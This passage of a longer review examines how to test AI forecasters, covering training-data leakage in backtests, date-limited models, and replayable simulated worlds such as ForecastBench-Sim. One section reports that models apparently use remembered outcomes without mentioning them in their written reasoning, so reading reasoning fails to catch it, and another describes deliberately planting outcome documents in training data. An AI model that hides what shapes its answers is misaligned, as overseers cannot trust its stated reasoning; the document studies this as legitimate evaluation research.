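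A tester could instead use only events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. But developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't promise that the model knows nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. It may have guessed, since newspapers had in October discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

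A model's usable knowledge can also end before its published cutoff date, by up to eight months among the 15 models Jia (2026) tested in *HindsightBench*. *FinCutBench* (2026) takes a similar approach in finance, using a set of factual questions for each month to find when a model's accuracy starts to decline. Testers therefore have to measure the cutoff for the kind of question they plan to ask.

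Even a date in the prompt can lead a model to draw on what it learned about that period in training. Jia gave models monthly economic data, using only figures available at the time, and asked for trading ideas. All six models from 2026 gave more pessimistic answers about crisis months, relative to calm ones, when the prompt included the date as well as the data. When Jia moved the dates by five and a half years, the pessimism followed the false dates. A brief that begins "It is September 2008" may therefore produce a cautious recommendation that has little to do with the facts it contains.

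### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only what it would have known at the time. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 477 questions and nine models. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to ignore everything after the start of 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read so much about elections and wars.

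Li and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch the remaining leakage. A model can apparently use its knowledge of the outcome without mentioning it. In models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others, 0.086 Brier points against 0.064.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces TimeSPEC, a more thorough attempt to check the reasoning behind a forecast. A model searches for old pages and writes a forecast with its reasons. A second step splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one first became public. If any claim is too recent, the system searches again and rewrites the forecast. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

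To measure leakage, the researchers also estimate how much each claim matters. They show the model different subsets of the claims and calculate how much adding a given claim changes the score on average. This average is called the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The leakage rate is the share of the claims' total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast. Suppose a forecast from 2011 rests on three claims: Target has never run stores abroad, Zellers is declining, and Target's Canadian shelves stood empty in the first year. If their influence is 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, the leakage rate is 60%, even though only the third claim dates from after the forecast.

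Three models were tested on 1,942 old questions. When they were only given an instruction about the date, their leakage rates were 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0%. Date-filtered search raised the rates to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. TimeSPEC lowered them to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and the forecasts kept most of the accuracy that search had added.

The effect of checking on accuracy varied by task. It was almost zero for US Supreme Court cases, which depend largely on precedent. In another task, a model ranked stocks as of 1 December 2019, before anyone outside China had reason to expect a pandemic, by their returns over the next half-year. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, the model scored 0.704 with only an instruction about the date, and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues regard the lower figure as what an honest analyst could have achieved. That figure seems too high, because 12.2% of the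 influence on the TimeSPEC forecasts still came from leaked claims.

A claim check also has a more basic limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It can block claims about later events, but the model still remembers those events. A model that remembers Target's empty shelves could write a brief for 2011 that focuses on inventory software, the speed of the opening and the company's lack of experience abroad. Every claim in the brief would date from 2011 or earlier, but the model would have selected them using its knowledge of what happened later.

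### Why comparing before and after doesn't work

If leakage is hard to prevent, testers need to know how much it adds to a score. They usually compare a model's results on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect memory if it did much better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can't tell testers how much leakage adds, because a backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has in the months around its cutoff, before its knowledge goes stale. Leakage is what the model has learned about the outcomes themselves.

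To demonstrate the problem, Zhang and Stadie ran the check where leakage was impossible. They gave five leading models ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to human forecasts. A tester looking for leakage would have flagged all four, although none of them could have memorized the answers.

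Having more questions doesn't help. Suppose two models both have a Brier score of 0.12 before their cutoff and 0.18 after it. One is honest and simply knew more about the earlier period. The other would have scored 0.18 on the earlier questions too, but remembered enough of the answers to gain 0.06. Their scores are identical. In general, a tester observes

measured score = honest score − inflation,

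and has no way to divide the measured score between the two terms. If the measured score is 0.12, the honest one could be anything from 0.12 to 1, the worst possible, and a larger sample would only measure the 0.12 more precisely.

If a model scores the same on questions from before and after its training cutoff, it may still have remembered answers to the older questions, which it would otherwise have found harder.

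The same objection applies to some of the evidence that telling models to ignore what they know doesn't work. Li and colleagues gave this instruction to two models and asked them the same questions about late 2024. Only one model had a training cutoff after that period, and it scored better (0.136 against 0.204, where lower is better). Some of its advantage may have come from knowing the background to those months rather than the answers. The instruction still failed, because it covered the background too, but the gap doesn't show how many outcomes the model had memorized.

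### How much a partial memory adds

Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a given amount of leakage improves a score. Let h be the forecast that the model would make honestly, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome, by a fraction w between 0 and 1:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The error of the forecast is then

p − y = (1 − w)(h − y).

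Call the honest Brier score b₀ = (h − y)². Squaring the error gives a measured score of (1 − w)²b₀, so the inflation is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w).

If the model uses half of the leaked signal, w is 0.5 and w(2 − w) is 0.75, so its score improves by three-quarters as much as it would with perfect memory. Halving an error removes three-quarters of the penalty because the Brier score squares errors.

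Consider the adviser who in 2011 gave a 10% chance that Target would announce its withdrawal from Canada before the end of 2015. The honest Brier score is 0.81, and leakage would change it as follows:

| Fraction of the leaked signal used (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.81 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.40 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.03 | 96% |
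| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A forecast of 55% wouldn't strike anyone as suspicious. It looks like the view of a cautious analyst who had doubts about the plan.

By the same formula, leakage matters most where the honest forecast was badly wrong. The same adviser gave a 90% chance that at least 100 stores would open by the end of 2013, and they did. The honest score was 0.01, so even perfect recall of the outcome could improve it by only 0.01. Leakage has a large effect only when the outcome was surprising and the model has read enough about it. The average contamination rate across all questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a backtest exaggerates a system's ability.

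Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They further trained two copies of an open Alibaba model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's documents revealed the outcomes of forecasting questions. When no documents revealed a question's outcome, the two copies did equally well. One such document gave the copy with leaks an advantage of about 0.01 Brier points, and 64 gave it 0.063. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted the pattern well except on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read and the formula overestimated the effect.

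The assumption that leaked information makes forecasts more accurate won't always hold. A model may remember early reports that Target's opening had gone well and become more confident in a plan that failed. But a better-informed forecaster should do better on average, and the copy with the leaks did.

### Measuring the leak from outside

A tester can't detect the inflation from the scores alone and needs something to compare them with. Zhang and Stadie propose two references, a known training cutoff and a model that certainly hasn't seen the answers.

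The cutoff method separates a model's legitimate knowledge, which should change gradually from month to month, from its memorized outcomes, which stop at the cutoff. If the model's Brier score worsens suddenly at the cutoff, say from 0.12 to 0.15, the sudden part of the change is due to leakage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students just above and just below a pass mark.

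The method needs an accurate cutoff date, which Jia's results show is not always available. It also misses some leakage, because models may have read little about events from the final weeks before the cutoff, when reporting on them had only begun. Most importantly, it measures leakage only near the cutoff. A small jump in 2025 doesn't show how much the model remembers about a case from 2011, which people have had 14 more years to write about. Extending the estimate further back requires an assumption about how performance without leakage changes over time, and that assumption failed on Zhang and Stadie's own data from programming tasks.

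The alternative is to compare the model with a clean one on the same questions. Suppose the model under test scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.16 and 0.19 over the same periods. The clean model's change of 0.03 can't come from leakage. If the timing of the questions affects both models equally, the other 0.03 of the tested model's change is inflation from leakage, and its score before the cutoff would be about 0.15 without it. This difference-in-differences estimate doesn't require the two models to be equally good.

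A weak model is often a poor comparison because it makes little use of recent information. When Zhang and Stadie compared a 2026 model with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated inflation rose to 0.055. The estimate wasn't significant when they used a better-matched model.

They tried the methods on their two copies with planted leaks before applying them to commercial models. The jump appeared at the right date and only in the copy that had read the outcomes, but it was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Most of the planted documents reported that something had not happened, so the copy became more likely to answer no in general, which hurt its later forecasts and widened the gap. A jump is therefore more reliable as evidence of leakage than as a measure of its size.

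Among leading models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. ForecastBench had archived forecasts that two related models made before anyone knew the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), but this result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies instead, the fall was 0.034 and not statistically significant. They found no significant jump for three other leading models, and the apparent leakage disappeared in all five models that they compared with a matched model.

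These results are evidence against large leaks, but they don't rule out small ones. The matched comparisons could reliably detect only inflation of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. In October 2025, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on ForecastBench was 0.020. Leakage too small for the comparisons to detect could therefore make an ordinary system look like a superforecaster in a backtest.

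For a strategic decision from 2011, the comparison requires a model that was trained on no text from after 2011 and that responds to timing the way the tested model does. Several groups have trained models that meet the first condition.

### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before an event can't recall that event. Finance researchers have been the main users of these date-limited models, because they test trading signals on past prices, where a little foresight can be very profitable. They usually train a separate model for each year, using only text from before that year's cutoff.

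*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of language models with training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To check whether information from after the cutoff had leaked into training, the researchers gave each model a list of American presidents and asked for the next name. No model correctly named a president who took office after its cutoff. But the models also gave the wrong name in 16 of 83 cases where the president took office before the cutoff, so some of the failures on later presidents may reflect limited ability rather than an absence of leakage.

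In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Chat models also need example conversations, and modern examples could introduce knowledge from after a model's cutoff. The team therefore built their examples from each year's documents, using only words from the source text and a list of connecting words such as "and" and "the".

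They then estimated lookahead bias, the financial term for the advantage of having seen the future. For 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024, a model judged whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the researchers compared its answer with the next day's return. They ran the test once with models whose cutoff came before each headline and once with the 2024 model throughout. To isolate the effect of hindsight, they split the 2024 model's answer into the clean model's answer and the difference between them:

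biased signal = clean signal + (biased signal − clean signal).

An increase of one standard deviation in the difference went with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher, with a t-statistic of 10.65. This is very strong statistical evidence that knowing the future gave the 2024 model an advantage.

Hindsight accounts for less than half of such a model's apparent ability. The clean models' signal was worth 28.3 basis points per standard deviation and the 2024 model's was worth 33.0, an increase of about a sixth. Some of that increase may come from slightly better reading of headlines, since the 2024 model scored a little higher than the older ones on general tests. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, partly because every model trained on about the same amount of text. But the comparison can't fully separate better reading from memory, which is the difficulty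 Zhang and Stadie describe.

Other groups have used much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. It also describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that can output the name of the American president in 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. Even old books can leak later information, because libraries add catalogue notes and later editors add prefaces.

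Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, found that later text easily gets into the training data when training a model on Chinese texts from before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a much more careful cleaning, Liu still found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

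The more serious problem is that the clean models are weak. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which guessing gives about 25%. The scores below come from different research groups, so small differences mean little:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, the 1913 model | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
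| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 27.6% |
| DatedGPT-Instruct | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

An automatic judge rated ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers above those of a small modern chat model in only 12% to 17% of comparisons. The models that organizations use for strategic advice are far stronger than any in the table.

Larger date-limited models may close some of the gap. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and argue that earlier models were weak mainly because they were small. On some tests of common sense, their best model came within a few points of Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. But it scored 35.1% on ARC-Challenge against Gemma's 54.9%, so they overstate the case when they write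 that models lose "very little" by avoiding lookahead. Their training text also begins in 2013, two years after Target's decision. There is far less digital text from earlier decades, and more computing power won't add to it.

Researchers can accept this weakness because they often want to know whether news predicts returns at all. A study by He and colleagues compared trading strategies based on ChronoGPT-Instruct and on a larger modern model. The ChronoGPT-Instruct strategy had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for the larger model's strategy. They concluded that at least 54% of the predictability in the news was real, and that the rest came from a mix of leakage and the larger model's greater ability.

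A good backtest by DatedGPT would not give an organization a track record for the adviser it intends to use. A poor one would not count against a much more capable system either. Models like DatedGPT are also poor references for measuring another model's leakage, because comparison with a weak model exaggerates how much leakage inflated the other model's score.

### Old strategic decisions as test cases

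Strategic decisions are harder to backtest than ordinary forecasting questions. The best-documented cases, such as Target's expansion into Canada, are also the ones that appear most in models' training data. Many became famous because the result surprised people, and Zhang and Stadie found that leakage raises scores most when results are surprising.

Removing names and dates may not be enough to disguise a famous case. Jia cites research on stock forecasts in which a lookahead advantage survived the removal of company names. Strategic cases are probably harder to disguise, because the details that matter for the decision also identify the case. Few companies other than Target have bought the leases of a failing Canadian chain and opened more than a hundred stores within a year. If the tester removes such details, the system is judging a different, much vaguer decision.

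The archives also overrepresent survivors. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked about its third-quarter 2025 revenue, and the right answer would have been zero. But newspapers soon stop writing about a closed company, so a test built from news reports is unlikely to include that question.

Suppose 30 of every 100 foreign market entries make money, and an archive contains all 30 successes but only half of the 70 failures. The success rate in the archive is 30 out of 65, or 46%. A system that gives every entry a 46% chance would look perfectly calibrated in the backtest but be much too optimistic in use. Spectacular failures have the opposite effect, because people write books and articles about them and they end up overrepresented. It's hard to know which effect is larger in a given archive.

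Later corrections can change the record of the companies that remain. In 2002, Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A backtest that uses the revised figures would give the system evidence of trouble that investors did not have at the time.

Many decisions from one period can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can do very well on questions about 2025 by betting everything on one outcome of the 2024 presidential election. Similarly, a system that rejected every investment would have done well on decisions from 2007, whatever its reasons. Testers should therefore use several separate periods, with a different forecast date in each. They should not try many versions of a system on the same cases and keep the best, since some will do well by luck, as investors know from testing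 trading strategies.

An organization's own files avoid some of these problems. A model has probably not read a company's unpublished papers on an old board decision, and the dates on them are usually reliable. The tester can also give the model the original papers instead of writing a new brief. A summary of Target's position written today would probably mention the inventory software because it turned out to matter, and even a weak adviser would then spot the danger. The company would still have to remove later notes from the files and check whether its results had made the news. It would also have far fewer than 153 cases.

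Even a perfect archive records only what happened under the option the organization chose. The tester can score a system's forecasts about the stores Target opened in Canada and the losses that followed, but not its recommendation on whether to enter the country. A company's own files have sales figures and progress reports for projects the board approved, but usually only a proposal and meeting minutes for those it rejected.

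## Scoring forecasts in simulated worlds that can be replayed

A tester can save a simulated world, run it forward, then return to the saved point, change one thing and run it again. The difference between the runs shows what the change caused, so the tester can score a forecast of that effect. Nobody can do this for Target's entry into Canada, because real events can't be rerun.

In 2017 IARPA, whose tournament produced the first superforecasters, proposed a programme called FOCUS to test human forecasters in simulated worlds that can be replayed. Intelligence analysts who review a failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and such conclusions can become standard practice. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that the lessons organizations draw this way are usually right.

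### Rerunning games of Civilization

One of the simulated worlds in FOCUS was Civilization V, a strategy game in which players build cities, fight wars and develop technologies. The computer played every side. Forecasters then read a "world report" of up to 57 pages about one game and answered what-if questions about it. In one game, the Inca had become by far the strongest power by turn 500, and the question was whether they would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could rerun the game many times without the river and count how often the Inca still became by far the strongest power.

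Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations. They came first of four teams, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team from the research firm Raytheon BBN scored 0.37 above the control group. It had recruited members of the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and taken them through an eight-step process. The epidemiologists who had advised the superforecasters also made their own forecasts for one of the simulations, a pandemic, and Mellers said these were "way off".

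Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, began with base rates. The rules allowed each team a small number of practice games, and Karger's team had run 50 with six players each. Before reading the report, Karger counted how often each outcome had occurred among those 300 players. The team waited until after this count to discuss what the missing river would change.

In 80,000 Hours' 2019 interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that good players may have sound instincts about the best move but none about moves they would never consider. If so, an adviser could choose well and still be bad at estimating what would have happened under the options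 it rejected.

Little has appeared about the later results. FOCUS researchers had published nothing when Quartz wrote about the programme in 2020. IARPA now describes it as a success in which hundreds of people took part, but its summary includes no scores. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a poster from the Raytheon BBN team, describes a competition with other simulations. Teams of three spent 12 hours on 18 questions. Averaging each member's earlier estimates with the final ones made the teams slightly more accurate. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes made them slightly less accurate. The differences were tiny, but they don't support the idea that people who are best at judging factual outcomes are also best at judging counterfactual ones.

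The first round of FOCUS suggests that people with good records on real events also do well on simulated counterfactuals. An organization needs to know the reverse, whether a good score in a simulation predicts good judgment in the real world, which Tetlock called "a complicated question". The game Civilization resembles the real world in that many causes interact, some choices are hard to reverse, and chance plays a part. But FOCUS tested only people, because the rules barred machine learning.

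### How ForecastBench-Sim works

Karger now works on a similar test for AI systems at the Forecasting Research Institute. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, and continued each game once to get the answers. An expanded *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) added two more simulators and continued each saved world 1,000 times.

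Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity, is the simplest example. The researchers run one of its cities for 20 game years without a mayor, then save its state as a snapshot. A program then writes a report on the city's current state, history and any disasters so far. For a city called Bruce, the report gives a population of 23,520, one fire station and two police stations. The model under test sees only this report and a list of questions, such as whether the population will be lower three years later.

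To get the answer, the researchers run the city forward from the snapshot many times. All chance events in a run depend on a starting number, called a seed, so each new seed produces a different future. If the population falls in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability of a fall, q, is 30%.

Real events don't come with a known q, which makes forecasts of them much harder to score. By the earlier formula, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. A tester who knows q can subtract it, which leaves the excess Brier score, (f − q)². For Bruce, three forecasts would score as follows:

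| Forecast | Brier score if the population falls | If it doesn't | Expected score | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.2125 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A forecast of 35% is much better than one of 50%, but if the tester sees only one future, the 50% forecast will score better three times in ten. Using single outcomes to tell the two forecasters apart would take about 83 independent questions like this one, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. Replays show the difference on the first question because they estimate q with a standard error of only about 1.4 percentage points. The tester still needs many questions to learn whether a forecaster is usually good, but no longer needs extra ones to average out luck.

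Simulating ten game years of Micropolis takes about a tenth of a second, so 1,000 replays finish in under two minutes. Because the researchers can create new worlds whenever they like, a model can't have read about the outcomes.

A tester can also use replays to answer conditional and causal questions. In the earlier example, the retailer tends to expand when the economy is strong. Suppose that chance determines whether the economy turns strong or weak after the snapshot. Profits rise in 52% of the replays in which the retailer happens to enter the foreign market and in 38% of those in which it stays out. These are the correct conditional forecasts. If the tester instead makes the retailer enter in 1,000 replays and stay out in another 1,000, profits rise in about 40% of the first set and about 50% of the second, which are the correct causal forecasts. The tester could also use these replays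 to grade the decision itself, since an adviser who recommended staying out would be right. Lee and colleagues asked their models only for forecasts, so nobody has yet used ForecastBench-Sim to test how well a model chooses.

The study tested 24 models, from older ones such as GPT-4.1 to recent ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared them with simple forecasts. One of these is the base rate, which is the average true probability for the same kind of question in the other cities or games.

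| Task | Simple forecast to beat | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City, events with a 5–95% chance | Base rate in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events | Base rate in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| Freeciv, events with a 5–95% chance | Base rate in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, rare events | Base rate in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Freeciv, after a revealed fact | Base rate in other games, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
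| Epidemic without a vaccine | New infections in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic without a vaccine | A simple epidemic equation | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic with a vaccine | New infections in other epidemics, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

### Rare disasters in a simulated city

Many strategic decisions depend on unlikely but very damaging events, such as a war or the loss of a main supplier. Tournaments are a weak test of forecasts of such events because so few of them happen. In Micropolis, fires, floods, plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can strike a city, and 1,000 replays are enough to measure how likely each one is.

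The Brier score is a poor measure for rare events. Suppose a flood has a 4% chance. A forecaster who says 8% gets an excess Brier score of 0.0016, and one who says 0.1% gets 0.0015. The second forecaster has all but dismissed the danger but scores slightly better. Lee and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic penalty for rare events, measured in bits:

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

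This gives 0.019 bits for the forecast of 8% and 0.158 bits for 0.1%, about eight times as much.

On 940 questions about events with a true chance of up to 5%, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true chances averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less.

However, some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose half of all cities have a 2% chance of flooding and half have 18%, and the report doesn't show which kind a city is. A well-calibrated forecaster would say 10% every time and be right on average. If a tester then keeps only the cities with a 2% chance, the same forecaster appears to overestimate the risk fivefold. The base rates show this effect too, averaging 17% on Freeciv's rare events when the true average was 2%.

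These results don't show that AI systems are generally alarmist. Comparing models with the base rate is fairer, because the choice of questions affects both. In Micropolis, the base rate had an average penalty of 0.124 bits. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a penalty of 0.048 bits, but eight of the 24 models did worse than the base rate.

Lee and colleagues chose questions by their true probability to avoid the worse mistake of scoring forecasters only on disasters that happened. People tend to do this after a crisis, when they ask who predicted it, and it rewards whoever exaggerates the most. The adviser who gave Target's withdrawal a high probability may have done the same for every company that expanded abroad.

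### Revealed facts in Freeciv

Strategists also have to revise their forecasts when they get news. To test this, the researchers played eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, each with five computer-controlled civilizations, and asked models about later turns. They then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90 and asked again. One question was whether Ghana and the Sammarinese would reach a cease-fire or armistice by turn 120, and the revealed fact was that a third civilization had gained at least four cities. The correct revised forecast is the share of replays with a cease-fire or armistice, counting only replays in which the third civilization made that gain.

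This is a conditional question, not a causal one, because a civilization that loses three cities, for example, was probably weak already.

When a fact clearly mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the revisions were the wrong size, and overall they did not improve the forecasts. Suppose a fact raises the true probability from 40% to 50%, and a model moves its forecast from 45% to 70%. Its excess Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.04, so the model would have done better to ignore the fact. On average, the forecasts moved by about 17 percentage points and the true probabilities by about seven. Some of the larger moves corrected a poor first forecast, so not all of them were overreactions.

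The models did worst with the most obvious news. When the news concerned the same quantity as the question, such as the loss of three cities before a question about the number of cities, 23 of the 24 models became less accurate.

Poor first forecasts were a bigger problem than poor revisions. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the news and then ignored the news would have had an average excess Brier score of 0.015. The best model scored 0.089 after receiving the news, and simply forecasting the base rate scored 0.064.

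No model beat the base rate either on the 750 ordinary Freeciv questions about events with a 5–95% chance of happening. The models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true chances averaged 50%, and their forecasts were barely higher for likelier events. But the base rate comes from 1,000 replays of each of seven other games, which the models did not see. In FOCUS, Karger's team had 50 practice games to start from. An organization would normally give its adviser the success rates of earlier ventures, so the Freeciv result may be better evidence of the danger of asking for forecasts without those rates than of how well the models would forecast with them.

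### Vaccinating a simulated population

The third simulator, Starsim, models the spread of a disease among 5,000 people. The researchers used it to test forecasts of an action's effects. Each report describes the first 20 days of an epidemic. The AI model forecasts how many more people will catch the disease by day 40 or day 60, first without a vaccine and then if a quarter, half or 90% of the population receives one on day 21. The vaccine cuts the risk of infection at each exposure by 95%. The researchers ran each saved epidemic forward 1,000 times under each option.

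The reports contain enough information for a good forecast. In the mildest epidemic, 431 people have caught the disease by day 20 and 327 of them are still infectious. Each person meets about six others a day, and each contact with an infectious person has a 3% chance of passing on the disease. The expected number of new infections on the next day is therefore

6 × 0.03 × 4,569 × 327 / 5,000 ≈ 54,

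where 4,569 is the number of people who haven't caught it yet. About 33 people recover each day, so the epidemic is growing. Vaccinating half the population cuts new infections to about 28 a day, fewer than the recoveries, and the epidemic starts to shrink. With a quarter vaccinated, there are about 41 a day and it continues to grow. In the replays, about 860 more people typically caught the disease by day 40 with a quarter vaccinated, 390 with half, and 55 with 90%.

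The models gave five percentiles instead of a single number. The scoring rule penalizes a 90th percentile of 500 people nine times as much if the outcome is 600 as if it is 400, because outcomes should rarely exceed the 90th percentile. As before, the researchers subtract the score of the true distribution.

All 23 models that answered every vaccine question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. That forecast is easy to beat, since even a crude guess would allow for vaccinating 90% of the population. Stronger evidence is that 22 of the 23 did better than if they had repeated their own forecasts for the epidemic without a vaccine, so their adjustments for the vaccine helped.

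Applying the epidemic equation above day by day gives a single number with no allowance for chance, yet only seven of the 24 AI models beat it on the epidemics without a vaccine. An organization that already has a good quantitative model of its problem may therefore gain little by asking an AI system for a number without giving it that model.

Lee and colleagues scored each vaccine forecast separately, so their scores also don't directly measure how well a model predicts the vaccine's effect, which is what a decision-maker needs to know. Suppose 1,200 people would catch the disease without the vaccine and 800 with it. A model that forecasts 1,000 and 600 gets both numbers wrong but the effect right. A model that forecasts 800 both times gets a perfect score for the forecast with the vaccine, but its forecasts imply that the vaccine does nothing and isn't worth buying.

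### From simulated worlds to real ones

A good score in a simulation matters to a board only if it predicts good forecasts about real events. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two ways.

The researchers first checked whether models set their 75th percentiles too low when forecasting real events, as they had in Freeciv. Outcomes should exceed well-calibrated 75th percentiles no more than 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time. The researchers then gave models historical data on measles in American states, from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Case counts twenty weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time on average, and all 28 models tested set it too low.

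So the models underestimated how large things could become in both a game and a real disease. Humans have similar trouble. After the simulated pandemic in FOCUS, Karger told Quartz that it's "really hard to predict exponential growth". An adviser with this weakness could easily set the worst case too low for a failing venture like Target's in Canada, where annual losses grew nearly eightfold in two years. But this is one shared mistake in two tests that both involve quantities that can grow quickly, so it doesn't show that a model without the mistake in Freeciv would also avoid it elsewhere.

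The researchers also compared their ranking of the models with three leaderboards for real-world questions. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers adjusted for general ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many other tests.

| Leaderboard | Correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | After adjusting for general ability |
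|---|---|---|
| Metaculus FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction markets | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The first two correlations may be high because more capable models do better on almost every test. ForecastBench-Sim's correlation with the Epoch index is 0.86, so a test of chemistry or programming might have produced a similar ranking. The adjusted figures are a better guide to whether the simulations measure forecasting skill in particular, but all three have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

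The weak agreement with ForecastBench is awkward because the same institute runs both. Missing data may partly explain it. Only 17 of the 24 models had ForecastBench scores, and six of the eight most capable models did not. Correlations tend to be lower among models of similar ability. The interval for the 0.37 correlation runs from −0.22 to 0.81, so the true agreement could be strong or absent.

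Even a perfect correlation would show only which model is better, not whether any of them is good enough. The rankings also vary by type of question within a simulation. In Freeciv, models that did well on rare events tended to do badly on ordinary ones (a correlation of −0.70), because giving low probabilities to everything helps on rare events and hurts on ordinary ones. An organization that chose an adviser by overall score might get one that is poor at the kind of question it cares about.

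One limit Lee and colleagues mention is that the true probabilities depend on everything in the saved world, but the models saw only a short report, which in Freeciv had no map. Some of the models' errors were therefore unavoidable. The missing information doesn't excuse their results on the epidemics, where the simple equation used only numbers from the report.

The researchers also ran every model with adjustable reasoning at its lowest setting. When they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. That comparison favours the constant forecast, because the researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly between 5% and 95%. They didn't test people or specialised forecasting systems like Cassi's, so it's unknown how the best AI systems compare with superforecasters on replayed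 worlds.

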